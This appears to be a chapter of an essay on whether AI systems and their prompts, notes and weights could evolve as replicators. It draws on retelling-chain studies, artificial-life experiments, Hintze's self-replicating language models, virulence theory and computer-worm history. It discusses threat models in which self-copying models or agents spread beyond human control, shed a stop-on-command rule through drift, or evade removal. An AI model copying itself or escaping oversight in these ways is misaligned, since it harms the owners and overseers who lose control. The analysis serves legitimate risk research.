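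Recommendation feeds are harder to classify. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) call culture that machines generate or mediate "machine culture", and argue that recommender algorithms are changing how people learn from one another. The algorithm selects what each user sees by predicting what that user will watch or share. Blackmore's answer to Winfield implies that this is still human selection, since posts succeed because people like them.

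Yet people can select something without controlling it. Bees select flowers by visiting some more than others, but no bee decides what flowers will look like. Similarly, the users of a feed affect what spreads by clicking, but none of them chooses the overall result. The engineers who run the feed have more power because they can change what the algorithm promotes. People therefore still do part of the selecting, but very few of them control it.

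A worm is a program that spreads copies of itself across a network. Blackmore listed worms that their creators had abandoned among her likely tremes, and they do spread without anyone directing them. But a reader of her essay pointed out that computers copy almost perfectly, and that a program with an error will usually not run. A worm that never changes can infect machines for years and be a serious nuisance outside its author's control, but it fails the test for a third replicator because nothing varies it.

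In ordinary use, the closest case to Blackmore's third replicator is one model's text being used to train another. The first model writes the text, software gathers it, and training makes the second model more likely to write in a similar way. The second model mostly picks up a pattern or style rather than an exact text. Developers still decide whether to train a model and which filters to use, but they cannot read all the text that goes in.

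Such a loop may also run out of variation. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) summarises experiments by Shumailov and others in which each model learned from the previous model's output. The models sometimes converged on the most likely outputs, and the rarer ones disappeared. There would then be little variation left to select from, unless people or other models kept adding new text.

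### When language models retell a text

Retelling is easier to study than training, because only the text changes. Researchers give a text to a language model with an instruction such as "rephrase this". They pass the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeat this many times, as in the children's game of telephone. Sperber used the crooked star to ask whether people copy a drawing or just redraw what they already know, and researchers can use these chains to ask the same about machines.

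Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023. As Perez and colleagues describe it, the models showed biases like those of people who retell stories, favouring gender stereotypes, threats, social information and negative details. Another early study, by Chuang and others, found that models, unlike people, had a strong bias towards factual information.

Perez and colleagues then tested six models on 20 texts written by people. They told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each chain ran for 50 steps, with five repetitions for each text. Software measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was at every step.

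For each of these properties, they fitted a line that predicts its value in the final text from its value in the original:

final value = *I* + *s* × original value

Texts keep their differences if the slope *s* is close to 1 and end up alike, wherever they started, if it is close to 0. The researchers call the point where texts converge an "attractor". Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, and attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length. The outcome of a long chain often differed significantly from that of a single step.

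Texts can be pulled strongly towards an attractor over 50 retellings even if each retelling copies fairly well. If every retelling preserved 95% of the difference between two texts, only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, would be left after 50. The slope across a single retelling is much like heritability in biology, and a value of 0.95 is easily high enough for evolution. But selection would have to act often and strongly enough to outpace the pull towards the attractor.

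*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes what happened when a model repeatedly paraphrased or translated its own output. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it typically settled on one text that it then reproduced unchanged, or on a short cycle of texts. In other conditions, the texts could keep diverging. A text reproduced unchanged is copied with perfect fidelity, but without variation it cannot improve.

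Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured what happens to particular facts. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 pieces of information in it. They then ran 100 chains of 100 steps each, in which Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash passed the article along. At each step, they told the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent.

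On average, 8.8 of the 26 items survived. Most of the loss happened within the first 20 steps, and the number then stayed at around nine. If every item had faced the same small risk at each step, about 21 would have remained after 20 steps. So the models copied some facts very reliably and dropped others almost at once. Names and places tended to survive, while quotations, hedges and details of the evidence tended to be lost. Asking the model to rewrite the last version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost items.

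The instruction explains part of the loss, since a model told to share the important parts must leave something out. But the models selected which parts were important, and other experiments in the same paper found a similar drift when they measured confidence and emotion instead of counting facts. Texts that began at different levels moved towards moderate confidence and a flat tone.

These chains show machines varying text in a consistent direction, but they provide little evidence about selection between texts. Every version gets exactly one successor, so none can leave more copies than another. Only the facts within a text compete, and the experiment tracks how they are lost rather than how new ones spread. To test for selection, researchers would need to generate several retellings at each step and let something other than their own choice determine which continued.

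Developers can still influence the drift. Perez and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) could move an attractor or change its strength. Developers would first need to know where their models pull a text. They would have to run long chains to find out, because a bias too small to notice in one answer can build up over many.

Human readers might supply the missing selection by choosing what to share. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people either an original text or a version retold 100 times. Readers found the retold versions more credible and more polished, but remembered fewer facts from them. If people shared whatever seemed most credible, the retold versions would spread faster than the originals, even though readers would learn less from them. Whether people would share the retold versions more has not yet been tested.

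## When digital copying becomes evolution

A computer normally copies a file exactly, so a million copies of one model's weights have no differences for selection to act on. If several models are in circulation, the one that people or programs copy most will become the most common, as the faster file did in the earlier example. But this only changes the proportions of existing models. New models can evolve only if something alters the copies.

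Copying errors can supply the variation that evolution needs, but too many errors destroy what made a variant successful. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how high the error rate can go before this happens.

### The error threshold

Suppose that one variant is better at getting copied than all its competitors. In Eigen's simplest model, it persists only if

(1 − *u*)ᴸ > 1/σ

Here *u* is the chance of an error in copying any one symbol, *L* is the number of symbols in the variant, and σ is the variant's advantage, the number of copies it makes for each copy an average competitor makes. The left side is the variant's fidelity, the chance of copying every symbol correctly. The condition means that the variant's exact copies alone must outnumber the copies an average competitor makes.

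A variant of 2,000 symbols copied with an error rate of 0.0005 per symbol averages one error per copy. About 37% of copies (0.9995²⁰⁰⁰) are exact, so the variant needs a 2.7-fold advantage to persist. At 4,000 symbols, only about 14% of copies would be exact, and the variant would need a 7.4-fold advantage. If the length doubles, the error rate must halve to keep the required advantage at 2.7-fold.

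The same rule applies to the two files in the earlier example. The faster file had an advantage of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, so it needed a fidelity above 95.5%. When one copy in twenty was corrupt, its fidelity was 95%, just below that threshold.

Below the threshold, the outcome depends on what the errors do. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, distinguish losing the favoured variant from losing the whole population. If most flawed copies can still reproduce, the population survives as a mix of slightly different variants, but the favoured one is lost. If most errors are fatal, the population dies out unless each member leaves at least one working copy on average. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, points out that the usual calculation unrealistically assumes that no error is fatal. That assumption does not hold for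 computer programs, in which most errors are fatal.

The threshold also changes when many different sequences have the same effect, because a changed copy may work as well as the original. Inexact copying can therefore still be enough for evolution, as Godfrey-Smith argues. Eigen's formula covers only whether selection can maintain one exact sequence.

### Programs that evolved in simulated computers

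The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted programs that could both copy themselves and evolve. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) observed that computer viruses and worms copied themselves but did not evolve, and he doubted that they ever would. He called ordinary machine code "brittle" because almost any change to a working program breaks it.

Ray therefore built Tierra, a computer simulated in software, and gave it a language that tolerated changes better. The language had only 32 instructions. In ordinary machine code, an instruction to jump to another part of a program gives a numerical address, so one wrong digit sends the program to the wrong place. In Tierra, the jump instruction searched nearby memory for a matching pattern instead.

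Ray also used a simulated computer for safety. He worried that programs evolving on real machines could turn into viruses that kept changing and were hard to eradicate. Programs inside Tierra were only data, no more dangerous than a text file.

Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, in a memory that held 60,000 instructions. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time, and small flaws in the simulated processors produced variation. Programs that Ray had not designed appeared, including parasites that exploited other programs to get copied, programs immune to the parasites, and programs that exploited the parasites.

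In Tierra, selection depended only on how well programs copied themselves. Avida, a later system of the same kind, also gives programs extra processor time for doing calculations unrelated to copying, so its users can influence what evolves by choosing which calculations to reward.

Both systems started from a self-copying program that a person had written. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) showed that self-copying programs can also arise from random bytes. They filled a simulated environment with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a language where only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite itself, and split them again. Although nothing in the system rewarded copying, self-copying programs took over within 16,000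 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

Takeovers were about as common without random background errors as with them. They happened in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds, so few of the successes came from a lucky starting set. The researchers concluded that self-copying programs arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that included two of the same researchers, weakens that conclusion. The team used a detector that could find a self-copying program before it spread. When programs interacted, the first self-copier appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Generating programs completely at random took about 29 million. But when the researchers made roughly half of the random bytes instructions, random generation took only 450,000, and a further small adjustment reduced this to 94,000. Interaction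 was therefore not an especially good way to find self-copying programs, but they needed it to take over, because a program that cannot write to its neighbours cannot spread.

Self-copying programs also arise more easily in languages where they can be short. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried the language SUBLEQ, in which the shortest self-copying program they could write was 60 bytes long. None arose by chance in billions of executions, even in a modified version where 25 bytes were enough. When the researchers put one in by hand, it often took over.

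Longer programs can also be harder to preserve. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an older system, Coreworld, in which a fairly complex self-copying program died out because its copying mechanism introduced too many errors. An AI model's weights contain far more information than any of these programs, so a capable model will not arise from random bytes, and its evolution would have to start from something people had built.

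### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, tested whether language models could themselves be the replicators. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares five ways the models might reproduce.

| Method | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The exact weights | None | Reproduces but cannot evolve |
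| Retraining from a "genome" | A text that contains the training program | Errors when a model writes out the text | Evolves, in very small models |
| Copying and altering the weights | Slightly changed weights | Random changes made by the copying program | Dies out, stops changing, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teaching | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors when the parent writes out text | Passes on the genome well but the knowledge poorly |
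| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | Untested |

The genome in the second method is a Python program that a model writes out when it receives the prompt "Let there be life!" Running the program creates a new model and trains it to write out the same program after the same prompt, and the cycle repeats. The genome is both the instructions for building the offspring and the text the offspring has to reproduce. The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed that self-reproducing machines use a description in these two ways.

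Language models generate text partly at random, so they sometimes make mistakes, which serve as the mutations Hintze did not code by hand. A separate program, which he calls the box, runs each step under the same rules for every model and blocks the models from accessing the network or one another's files.

The first genome was 1,791 bytes long and produced a model with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze sampled 20 offspring genomes in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. If errors were independent, that is about one error per 5,000 bytes. Every flawed genome was useless. One, for example, saved the new model under a garbled name, so the box did not find it.

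Hintze then added about 1,000 bytes of comments, which Python ignores, to see whether a harmless mutation would be inherited. In one copy the word "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring had the same mistake.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote these genomes as Hintze's coding assistant. When he gave other models a similar task, five of nine flagship models wrote a genome that worked for at least two generations, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 models he ran on local machines succeeded. Only capable models could write a working genome, even though the models it builds are tiny.

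### From 5.5% to 92% fidelity

To test selection, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor replicator, with only about 5.5% of its offspring being exact copies. He gave its genome 48 lines that controlled settings such as the size of the new model and how fast it learned. These lines were written as Python comments, so an error in one could change a setting without breaking the program.

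Each model could use up to 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Part of this went to its own training, and producing each offspring took another trillion. The first replicator used 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring. On average only about 1.3 of those were exact copies, so it was barely replacing itself. The box pooled all the models' offspring and picked 100 at random for the next generation.

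In the first three generations after the start, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. But over 16 generations, average fidelity rose to 92%. Most of the improvement came from two mutations, one that made the new models slightly larger and one that made them learn faster. Each mutation deleted a line break, which disabled two of the 48 lines. By the end, all 88 models that could reproduce had inherited both mutations.

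Nobody chose which models would reproduce, so this experiment meets the first premise on a very small scale. But Hintze chose the budget and the rules, and designed the genome so that errors could improve it. The result also comes from only one population.

An earlier version failed because Hintze chose parents according to how few resources their training used. A mutant with broken settings barely trained at all and therefore filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, so its fitness was zero despite its many copies, and the population died out in the next generation.

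### Whatever selection ignores

Hintze next followed three single lines of descent to see what would happen to information that did not help with copying. In the first, the genome carried a shortened version of *Moxon's Master*, a story by Ambrose Bierce. Selection favoured reliable copying that used few resources, and the resources needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282.

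The second genome carried 100 facts, and its first model could answer questions about all of them. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors and the model answered 84 questions correctly. Again, knowing the facts had not affected which copies survived.

The third genome carried 64 letters that controlled a simple player in a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. This time the game score decided which offspring continued. The first player did no better than chance, but its descendants reached a perfect score in 107 steps, after 75 minutes on one graphics processor. Meanwhile, other parts of the genome got worse. An early mutation doubled the computing resources needed for copying, and a later one damaged the code that varied the player.

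Random change of this kind is called drift, and it could weaken human control in a way that the four premises leave out. The third premise is about traits that help a system spread and also weaken human control. But suppose a genome contained a rule to stop when a person says so, and the rule had no effect on copying. Errors would probably wear it away, as they did the story and the facts, even though losing it brought no advantage. To preserve the rule, people would have to ensure that copies without it left fewer descendants.

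### When the weights are the genome

Retraining a model in every generation takes a lot of computation. Copying the weights and changing a few at random would take much less, so Hintze built models that did this. Each model wrote out a program that copied the model's weights, altered some of them and saved the result. The program also contained a player for the falling-block game, and models with better players had more offspring.

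Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The first player got half the blocks right, and the average rose to only 57–60%. The best population reached 77%, making most of its gains early in the run before it stalled.

At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them. In another 12, a two-character change switched off mutation by turning the instruction that altered the weights into a comment. The program then made perfect copies, which took over because none of their offspring were broken. When Hintze ran 80 more populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, all of them died out.

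The earlier line of descent had mastered the same game because a special piece of code varied only the 64 letters that controlled the player. Random changes to the weights, however, affected both the player and the copying program. Most changes that had any effect damaged the copying program, so there was little chance of improving the player without breaking copying.

Selection for fidelity can therefore end evolution among digital replicators, because computers can copy files exactly, whereas copying in living things never becomes perfect. Hintze expects this to limit any line of models that copy their own weights. A model that has stopped evolving can still spread, and it would be as hard to remove as an old computer worm if it reached machines whose owners could not find it. So testing whether frontier models can copy themselves matters even if the copies never change.

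### Teaching a child model

Hintze also tried to reproduce Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a real language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model cannot output that material word for word, so a genome cannot contain everything the model learned.

Instead, the parent wrote a large amount of text, and a new model with random weights learned to match the parent's predictions on that text. The new model was also trained to write out the genome. After training on about 2 billion tokens, 13 of the 16 genomes it wrote worked, and 11 were exact copies.

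It learned much less of what its parent knew. Hintze gave both models seven standard tests and calculated

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

A child that guesses scores 0 on this measure, and one that equals its parent scores 1. For example, guessing on a four-choice test gives 25%, so if the parent scored 65% and the child 39.4%, recovery would be 14.4/40, or 0.36. The average recovery across Hintze's seven tests was also 0.36. The child answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with the parent's 79.

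More training text would probably help, but it is unclear how much. The curve that fits Hintze's results best levels off at a recovery of about 0.41, though a straight line fits them almost as well. He expects each further generation to lose more. The one grandchild he trained had no working offspring, but it had learned from only 100 million tokens.

Making the child took about two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that making 100 better children, each trained on five times as much text, would take four and a half years on one such card. That is too long for a hobbyist, but a company with 100 cards could do it in under three weeks. For a small model like this one, the loss of knowledge is a more serious obstacle than the computing time.

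### The exception Hintze left untested

Hintze concludes that tiny models can already evolve to do narrow tasks with few resources, and thinks a small replicator selected to exploit a security weakness is "within reach". He thinks large, capable models are not evolving this way, because teaching loses too much of their knowledge, and copying their weights either produces no variation or tends to eliminate it. The two kinds of model are also hard to combine, because the smallest model that wrote a working genome had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the one he reproduced by teaching.

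Hintze leaves one exception, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then fine-tunes the copy on a set of texts that the parent inherited and changed. The copy would keep most of its parent's knowledge, and each generation would need only a short training run. If the copy passed the texts on in turn, and changes to them affected how many offspring a model left, capable models could evolve. Hintze cites systems that do parts of this, such as models that write their own fine-tuning data, but he knows of none in which the texts are inherited, varied and selected.

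He would call this "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution, because the offspring would inherit what their parents had learned. The name makes little difference to whether people could control it, because selection can also act on deliberate changes.

Such a line of models might still stop evolving. A copy that skipped the fine-tuning would take less computation to make and be less likely to be faulty, so selection could favour it for the same reason that it favoured the 12 populations that stopped mutating. The benefits of fine-tuning might outweigh these disadvantages if the models' environment kept changing, for example because people kept repairing the security holes that let them spread.

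### What could evolve around a fixed model

An AI agent consists of model weights, code that lets it take actions, a prompt containing its instructions, and often files where it stores notes for later. Thousands of agents can use the same weights and differ in everything else. If a new agent starts with a copy of an older agent's files, it inherits any changes the older agent made to them.

These files avoid several of the problems that Hintze found. A computer can copy them exactly, so the error threshold does not limit their length. A language model can also rewrite one paragraph and leave the rest alone. A bad change may make an agent useless, but it does not damage the weights. One part of the system can therefore vary without disturbing the others, as happened in the lineage that mastered the falling-block game. Producing this variation also takes very little compute, because it requires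 no training.

The most direct evidence comes from agent code. Hintze cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which language models rewrite the code of agents, and work by Novikov and colleagues in which they improve other programs. He notes that the language model in these systems only supplies the variation and does not reproduce. A model that understands code should cause fewer fatal changes than random errors do, which would speed up evolution. But people set up these systems and decide what counts as an improvement.

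Prompts are shorter than most code and harder to break. A misspelt command can stop a program completely, but a badly worded sentence usually only makes an agent somewhat worse at its task. Because small changes to a prompt can have small effects, selection has more working variants to choose among. But a prompt that works well with one model may work poorly with another, so replacing the model could undo much of what selection had achieved.

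If agents pass on exact copies of their memory files, useful notes can last indefinitely, but so can useless or mistaken ones. If each agent instead summarises its notes for the next, details will probably disappear and biases build up, as they did in the chains of retold texts.

The replicator, or inherited unit, depends on which systems one compares. If two models have different weights, those weights can explain why one leaves more copies than the other. When agents share the same weights, the replicator must be a prompt, a file or a piece of code that differs between them. Researchers could test whether part of an agent is a replicator by changing it and seeing whether the change reaches later agents and affects how many there are.

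If a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it can stop every agent that depends on them by withdrawing the model, however much the agents' prompts and notes have changed. It loses that power once other people have copies of the weights. In either case, testing the model before release will not show how its agents behave after those prompts and notes have changed over many generations, so someone would have to keep testing the agents as they change.

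## When selection favours harm to the host

If an agent's prompts and notes change over many generations, they could become better or worse for the people who use the agent. Assuming the variants that spread best prevail, whatever they do to their hosts, harmful ones prevail only where the harm, or whatever causes it, leads to more copies.

Biologists have studied this most closely in parasites, where they call harm to the host virulence. A variant that ruins its hosts can outcompete others if it reaches new hosts fast enough, because selection acts only on the variants that exist now. Ebert and Bull (2008) quote the biologist George Williams, who wrote in 1966 that selection is "not a mechanism that can anticipate possible extinction". Biologists long assumed instead that parasites gradually become harmless, because a parasite that kills its host also destroys its own home.

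### The virulence model

In 1982, the biologists Roy Anderson and Robert May challenged the old assumption with a model that weighs what a parasite gains from harming its host against what it loses. It measures success by R₀, the average number of hosts that one infected host goes on to infect when nobody else has the parasite yet:

R₀ = β / (μ + α + γ)

- β is transmission, the rate at which an infected host passes the parasite on.
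- μ is host turnover, the rate at which hosts disappear for unrelated reasons, such as old age in animals or the replacement of an old computer.
- α is harm, the extra rate at which hosts die because of the parasite.
- γ is removal, the rate at which hosts get rid of the parasite and survive.

The denominator adds up the rates at which infections end. If the three rates total 0.4 a month, the average infection lasts 1/0.4, or 2.5 months. Multiplying this duration by β gives the average number of new infections each infection causes. The full model also multiplies β by the density of hosts that can catch the parasite, which the examples below treat as 1. A parasite can spread only if R₀ is above 1.

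If harm affected nothing else, R₀ would be highest when α was zero, and the old assumption would be right. But harm and transmission often rise together, as Cressler, McLeod and colleagues explain in *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (2015). A virus that multiplies faster inside its host has more copies to pass on, and the faster copying also does more damage as a by-product.

How much harm selection favours depends on how transmission changes as harm increases. According to *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, parasites evolve towards maximum harm if transmission rises in direct proportion to harm, and towards an intermediate amount if each further increase in harm adds less transmission.

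### A worked example

Suppose that β = 2√α, so that quadrupling the harm only doubles transmission. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the model and are not a forecast for any disease or program. R₀ is then greatest when

α = μ + γ

The favoured level of harm equals the rate at which infections would end anyway, and R₀ at that level is 1/√(μ + γ).

Suppose the hosts are computers, and a self-copying program makes them unusable at a rate of α per month. Owners replace machines for unrelated reasons at a rate of 0.1 per month, or after ten months on average.

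| Removal (γ) | Favoured harm (α) | R₀ at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Above 0.9 | None | Below 1, so the program dies out |

Faster removal favours more harm because a copy that the owner will soon delete anyway gains little by sparing the computer. The variant with a harm of 0.2 does best when removal is 0.1. When removal is 0.8, its R₀ is only 0.81 and it dies out, while the variant with a harm of 0.9 just survives. Increasing removal can therefore select for more harmful replicators unless removal is fast enough to eliminate them all.

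This assumes that the harsher variant already exists. If owners raise the removal rate from 0.1 to 0.8 before it appears, the milder program dies out and nothing replaces it. A gradual increase gives harsher variants more time to arise. Partial removal can also favour variants that are harder to remove, as antibiotics can favour resistant bacteria, but the example excludes this effect because every variant has the same removal rate.

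Even incomplete removal helps the hosts as a group here. Suppose that owners immediately replace each ruined machine with a clean one, and that cleaned machines can be reinfected. The infected share then settles at 1 − 1/R₀, which is 55% when removal is 0.1 and 5% when it is 0.8. Each remaining copy does more damage under the stronger removal, but there are so many fewer copies that the program ruins about 5 of every 100 machines a month, compared with about 11 under the weaker removal.

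*Beyond R0 Maximisation* (Lion and Metz, 2018) shows that selection maximises R₀ only in very simple settings. The rule can fail, for example, when hosts differ from one another or when several variants infect the same host. A variant that uses a shared host sparingly leaves more for its rivals, so selection usually favours more harmful variants when they share hosts.

Removal can therefore also reduce harm, by making shared hosts rarer. Cressler and colleagues describe an experiment by Ebert and Mangin in which replacing 80% of the hosts led to a less harmful parasite. Later researchers attributed the result to this effect. In other experiments, parasites became more harmful when their hosts died early, as the simple model predicts.

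### From parent to offspring, or between strangers

Biologists call transmission from parent to offspring vertical, and transmission between unrelated hosts horizontal. When a parasite spreads only vertically, as with beliefs that children learn only from their parents, anything that reduces the number of the host's offspring also reduces the number of the parasite's copies. A parasite that spreads horizontally can move to a new host before the harm it does to the old one affects its own survival.

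Lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, can spread by both routes. It can burst a cell and infect others, or insert itself into the cell's DNA and be copied whenever the cell divides. Berngruber and colleagues grew a strain that mostly burst cells alongside one that mostly stayed inside them. According to Cressler and colleagues, the strain that burst cells dominated early in the epidemic, when many bacteria were uninfected. Once most were infected, the milder strain outcompeted it, as the researchers' model had predicted.

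Vertical transmission usually makes parasites milder, but *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* warns against treating this as a rule. Helpful microbes can also spread between unrelated hosts. *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* lists gut bacteria, fungi that live with plant roots, and *Vibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that lives in squid. Vertical transmission is therefore only one way to tie a replicator's fate to its host's.

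Software can spread by either route. If a firm installs the same accounting program on every new computer, the program gains copies as the firm grows, which resembles vertical transmission. If the program ruins the firm's accounts, those copies may disappear along with the firm. A worm moves between strangers' machines, so it can keep spreading even if it ruins each machine soon after copying itself to the next.

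Software that satisfied users recommend also spreads between strangers, but how much it is copied depends on how well it serves its users. In the model, transmission would fall as harm rose, so the top of the fraction would shrink while the bottom grew, and selection would favour no harm at all. Such a program may come to dominate the market, and it would fit the premise that the best spreaders prevail without threatening its users.

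But users may be satisfied with a program that harms them, and recommend it, if the harm is hidden or takes years to appear. People may also choose to copy a program whose drawbacks fall on others, as when an employer buys monitoring software that the staff dislike. Selection depends on the decisions of whoever does the copying, so it protects other people only if that person considers their interests.

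### Evidence from real diseases

The trade-off between harm and transmission is disputed even for diseases. Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues (2019), in *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, searched more than 6,000 papers and found only 29 usable studies. Parasites that multiplied faster did more harm and transmitted better, but the data did not show whether these relationships generally level off, as the worked example assumes. Too few studies had measured both harm and transmission to test the link between them directly.

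The textbook case of evolving virulence is the myxoma virus, which people introduced into wild rabbit populations in the 1950s. It killed more than 99% of infected rabbits at first and later became less deadly, though never harmless. By contrast, a fish virus became more deadly after it moved from sockeye salmon to farmed rainbow trout in the late 1960s. For *Virulence evolution of a salmonid virus following a host jump*, Loeher, Kurath and colleagues (2025) infected trout with frozen samples of the virus collected over more than 40 years. At the trout farms' usual water temperature and the lower of two doses, the estimated chance of death was 19% with a sample from 1976 and 83% with one from 2016.

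Trade-off theory predicts that parasites selected for early transmission will harm their hosts more than those selected for late transmission. Silva and Koella (2025), in *Complex interactions in the life cycle of a simple parasite*, selected a mosquito parasite for either early or late transmission over six host generations. Contrary to this prediction, the parasites selected for late transmission killed their hosts sooner. An earlier experiment with a moth virus had the opposite result, as the theory predicts.

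Many common human viruses also spread very well while killing few people. Bull and Lauring (2014) argue in *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* that something other than host deaths must limit these viruses, because even a modest gain in transmission would outweigh so few deaths.

Kennedy (2023), in *Death is overrated*, puts numbers on this and suggests that detection is often the real limit. Consider a mild virus with an R₀ of 5 and infections that last five days. If a mutation raised its transmission by 1%, selection would favour it even if it also raised the death rate from almost zero to about 1%. Yet the common cold has not become that deadly. People who feel ill stay at home, and others avoid them, so a virus that causes obvious symptoms loses chances to spread. Kennedy adds this to the model:

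R₀ = β(1 − *fD*) / (μ + α + γ)

Here *D* is the share of infections that someone detects, and *f* is the fraction by which detection cuts transmission. Suppose *f* is 0.5 and a new variant transmits 10% better but raises *D* from 0.2 to 0.4. Its R₀ changes by a factor of 1.10 × 0.8/0.9, or about 0.98, so the original outcompetes it.

Detection matters for software too, because owners delete programs that they notice causing trouble. If owners of infected computers remove copies at a basic rate of 0.1 a month plus three times the rate of harm, the favoured harm falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and R₀ falls from 2.24 to 1.12. In this model, removal favours milder replicators when it targets the most harmful ones, although it favours more harmful ones when it hits every variant equally. Owners can only respond to harm that they notice, so a program that quietly copies private files may last longer than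 one that slows the computer down, even if the theft does more damage.

### Backups and redesigned environments

Unlike an animal, a digital host can be restored from a backup. A wiped computer can be running again the same day, so a program that does the equivalent of killing its host may delay the computer's owner by only a few hours. Restoring a clean backup also removes the program's copy from that machine.

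Repairing the damage without removing the program could make matters worse. Some vaccines protect animals from illness without stopping them from catching or spreading the infection. In theory, these vaccines select for more harmful strains, because those strains become less likely to kill the host before they can spread. Marek's disease, a viral disease of poultry, has become more virulent since farmers began vaccinating against it. Cressler and colleagues cite evidence that vaccinated chickens can keep very harmful strains in circulation that would otherwise die out. Similarly, a firm that keeps restoring damaged files but leaves the program running could favour more harmful versions of it.

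Regularly wiping machines also helps only if the wiping is thorough. *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* treats cleaning farms between flocks of chickens as an added death rate for the pathogen. If farms are cleaned every *T* months and a share *a* of infections survives each cleaning, the added rate is −ln(*a*)/*T* per month.

In the computer example with a removal rate of 0.1, suppose owners also wipe all their machines every three months. If 20% of the program's copies survive in backups, the added rate is 0.54 and the harm that selection favours rises from 0.2 to 0.74. If 5% survive, the added rate is 1.0 and the program dies out.

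People can also change the environment in which a replicator spreads. They can repair the flaw that lets it in, which leaves fewer hosts, or limit the connections between groups of machines. Experiments with viruses that infect bacteria suggest that limiting connections can also make the surviving replicators less harmful. In a well-connected population, a harmful strain can keep finding new hosts. When the viruses could infect only nearby bacteria, harmful strains used up the hosts around them, and selection favoured milder strains.

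Animals cannot redesign their surroundings in this way in response to a parasite. The virulence model therefore cannot predict what digital replicators will do unless it includes how people will respond, but it can show which responses are likely to backfire.

### What computer worms did

Computer worms are the closest historical test, because they copied themselves between strangers' machines without the owners' consent. The first version of Creeper, an early example from 1971, was meant to move between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. A later version copied itself, and programmers then wrote another program, Reaper, to delete it.

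Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the first worm to attract wide public attention and released it on the evening of 2 November 1988. As Spafford explains in *The Internet Worm Incident*, it used flaws in common programs on some versions of Unix to break into machines and copy itself. It kept recopying itself and used up computing resources. Administrators who tried to stop its processes found new ones appearing faster than they could end them, and restarting a machine helped for only a few minutes.

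According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, or up to about a tenth of the more than 60,000 on the network. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It used up staff and computing time but did no permanent damage.

The worm had no variants for selection to act on, so its mildness is not evidence that selection favours mild worms. GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage. The worm's heavy use of resources made it easy to notice, which fits Kennedy's point about detection.

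Later worms spread more widely or did more harm. Code Red had infected 359,000 computers by 19 July 2001, less than a week after its release. In March 2004, the Witty worm infected 12,000 machines within half an hour, even though it damaged data on their disks. A worm that spreads this fast can ruin its hosts with little effect on its spread, because it has already copied itself to other machines. Witty quickly ran short of new hosts, since it could infect only computers running certain security products from one company.

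None of these worms took over the world's computers from the people who used them. Each relied on particular flaws and, unlike the parasites in Tierra, did not evolve, so it could not get back in once owners repaired those flaws. The Morris worm also prompted broader repairs. A GAO official said in July 1989 that security had improved on many computers since the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*.

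Worms also depended on people to supply electricity, replace broken parts and keep the network running. People did this for their own reasons and got nothing from the worms. If a worm had left computers useless for everything else, their owners would have had no reason to keep them switched on.

Malware as a whole has lasted much longer than any one worm. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) compares 25 years of malware history to ecological succession, in which one community of species replaces another. But the variation that individual worms lacked came from people, who wrote most of the new programs.

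The history of computer worms is therefore reassuring mainly about replicators that cannot adapt and that nobody wants to keep. One round of repairs would not stop a program that could find new flaws. If the program also did useful work, it would be harder to remove because its owners would lose something by deleting it.

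## Would competition make AI systems selfish?

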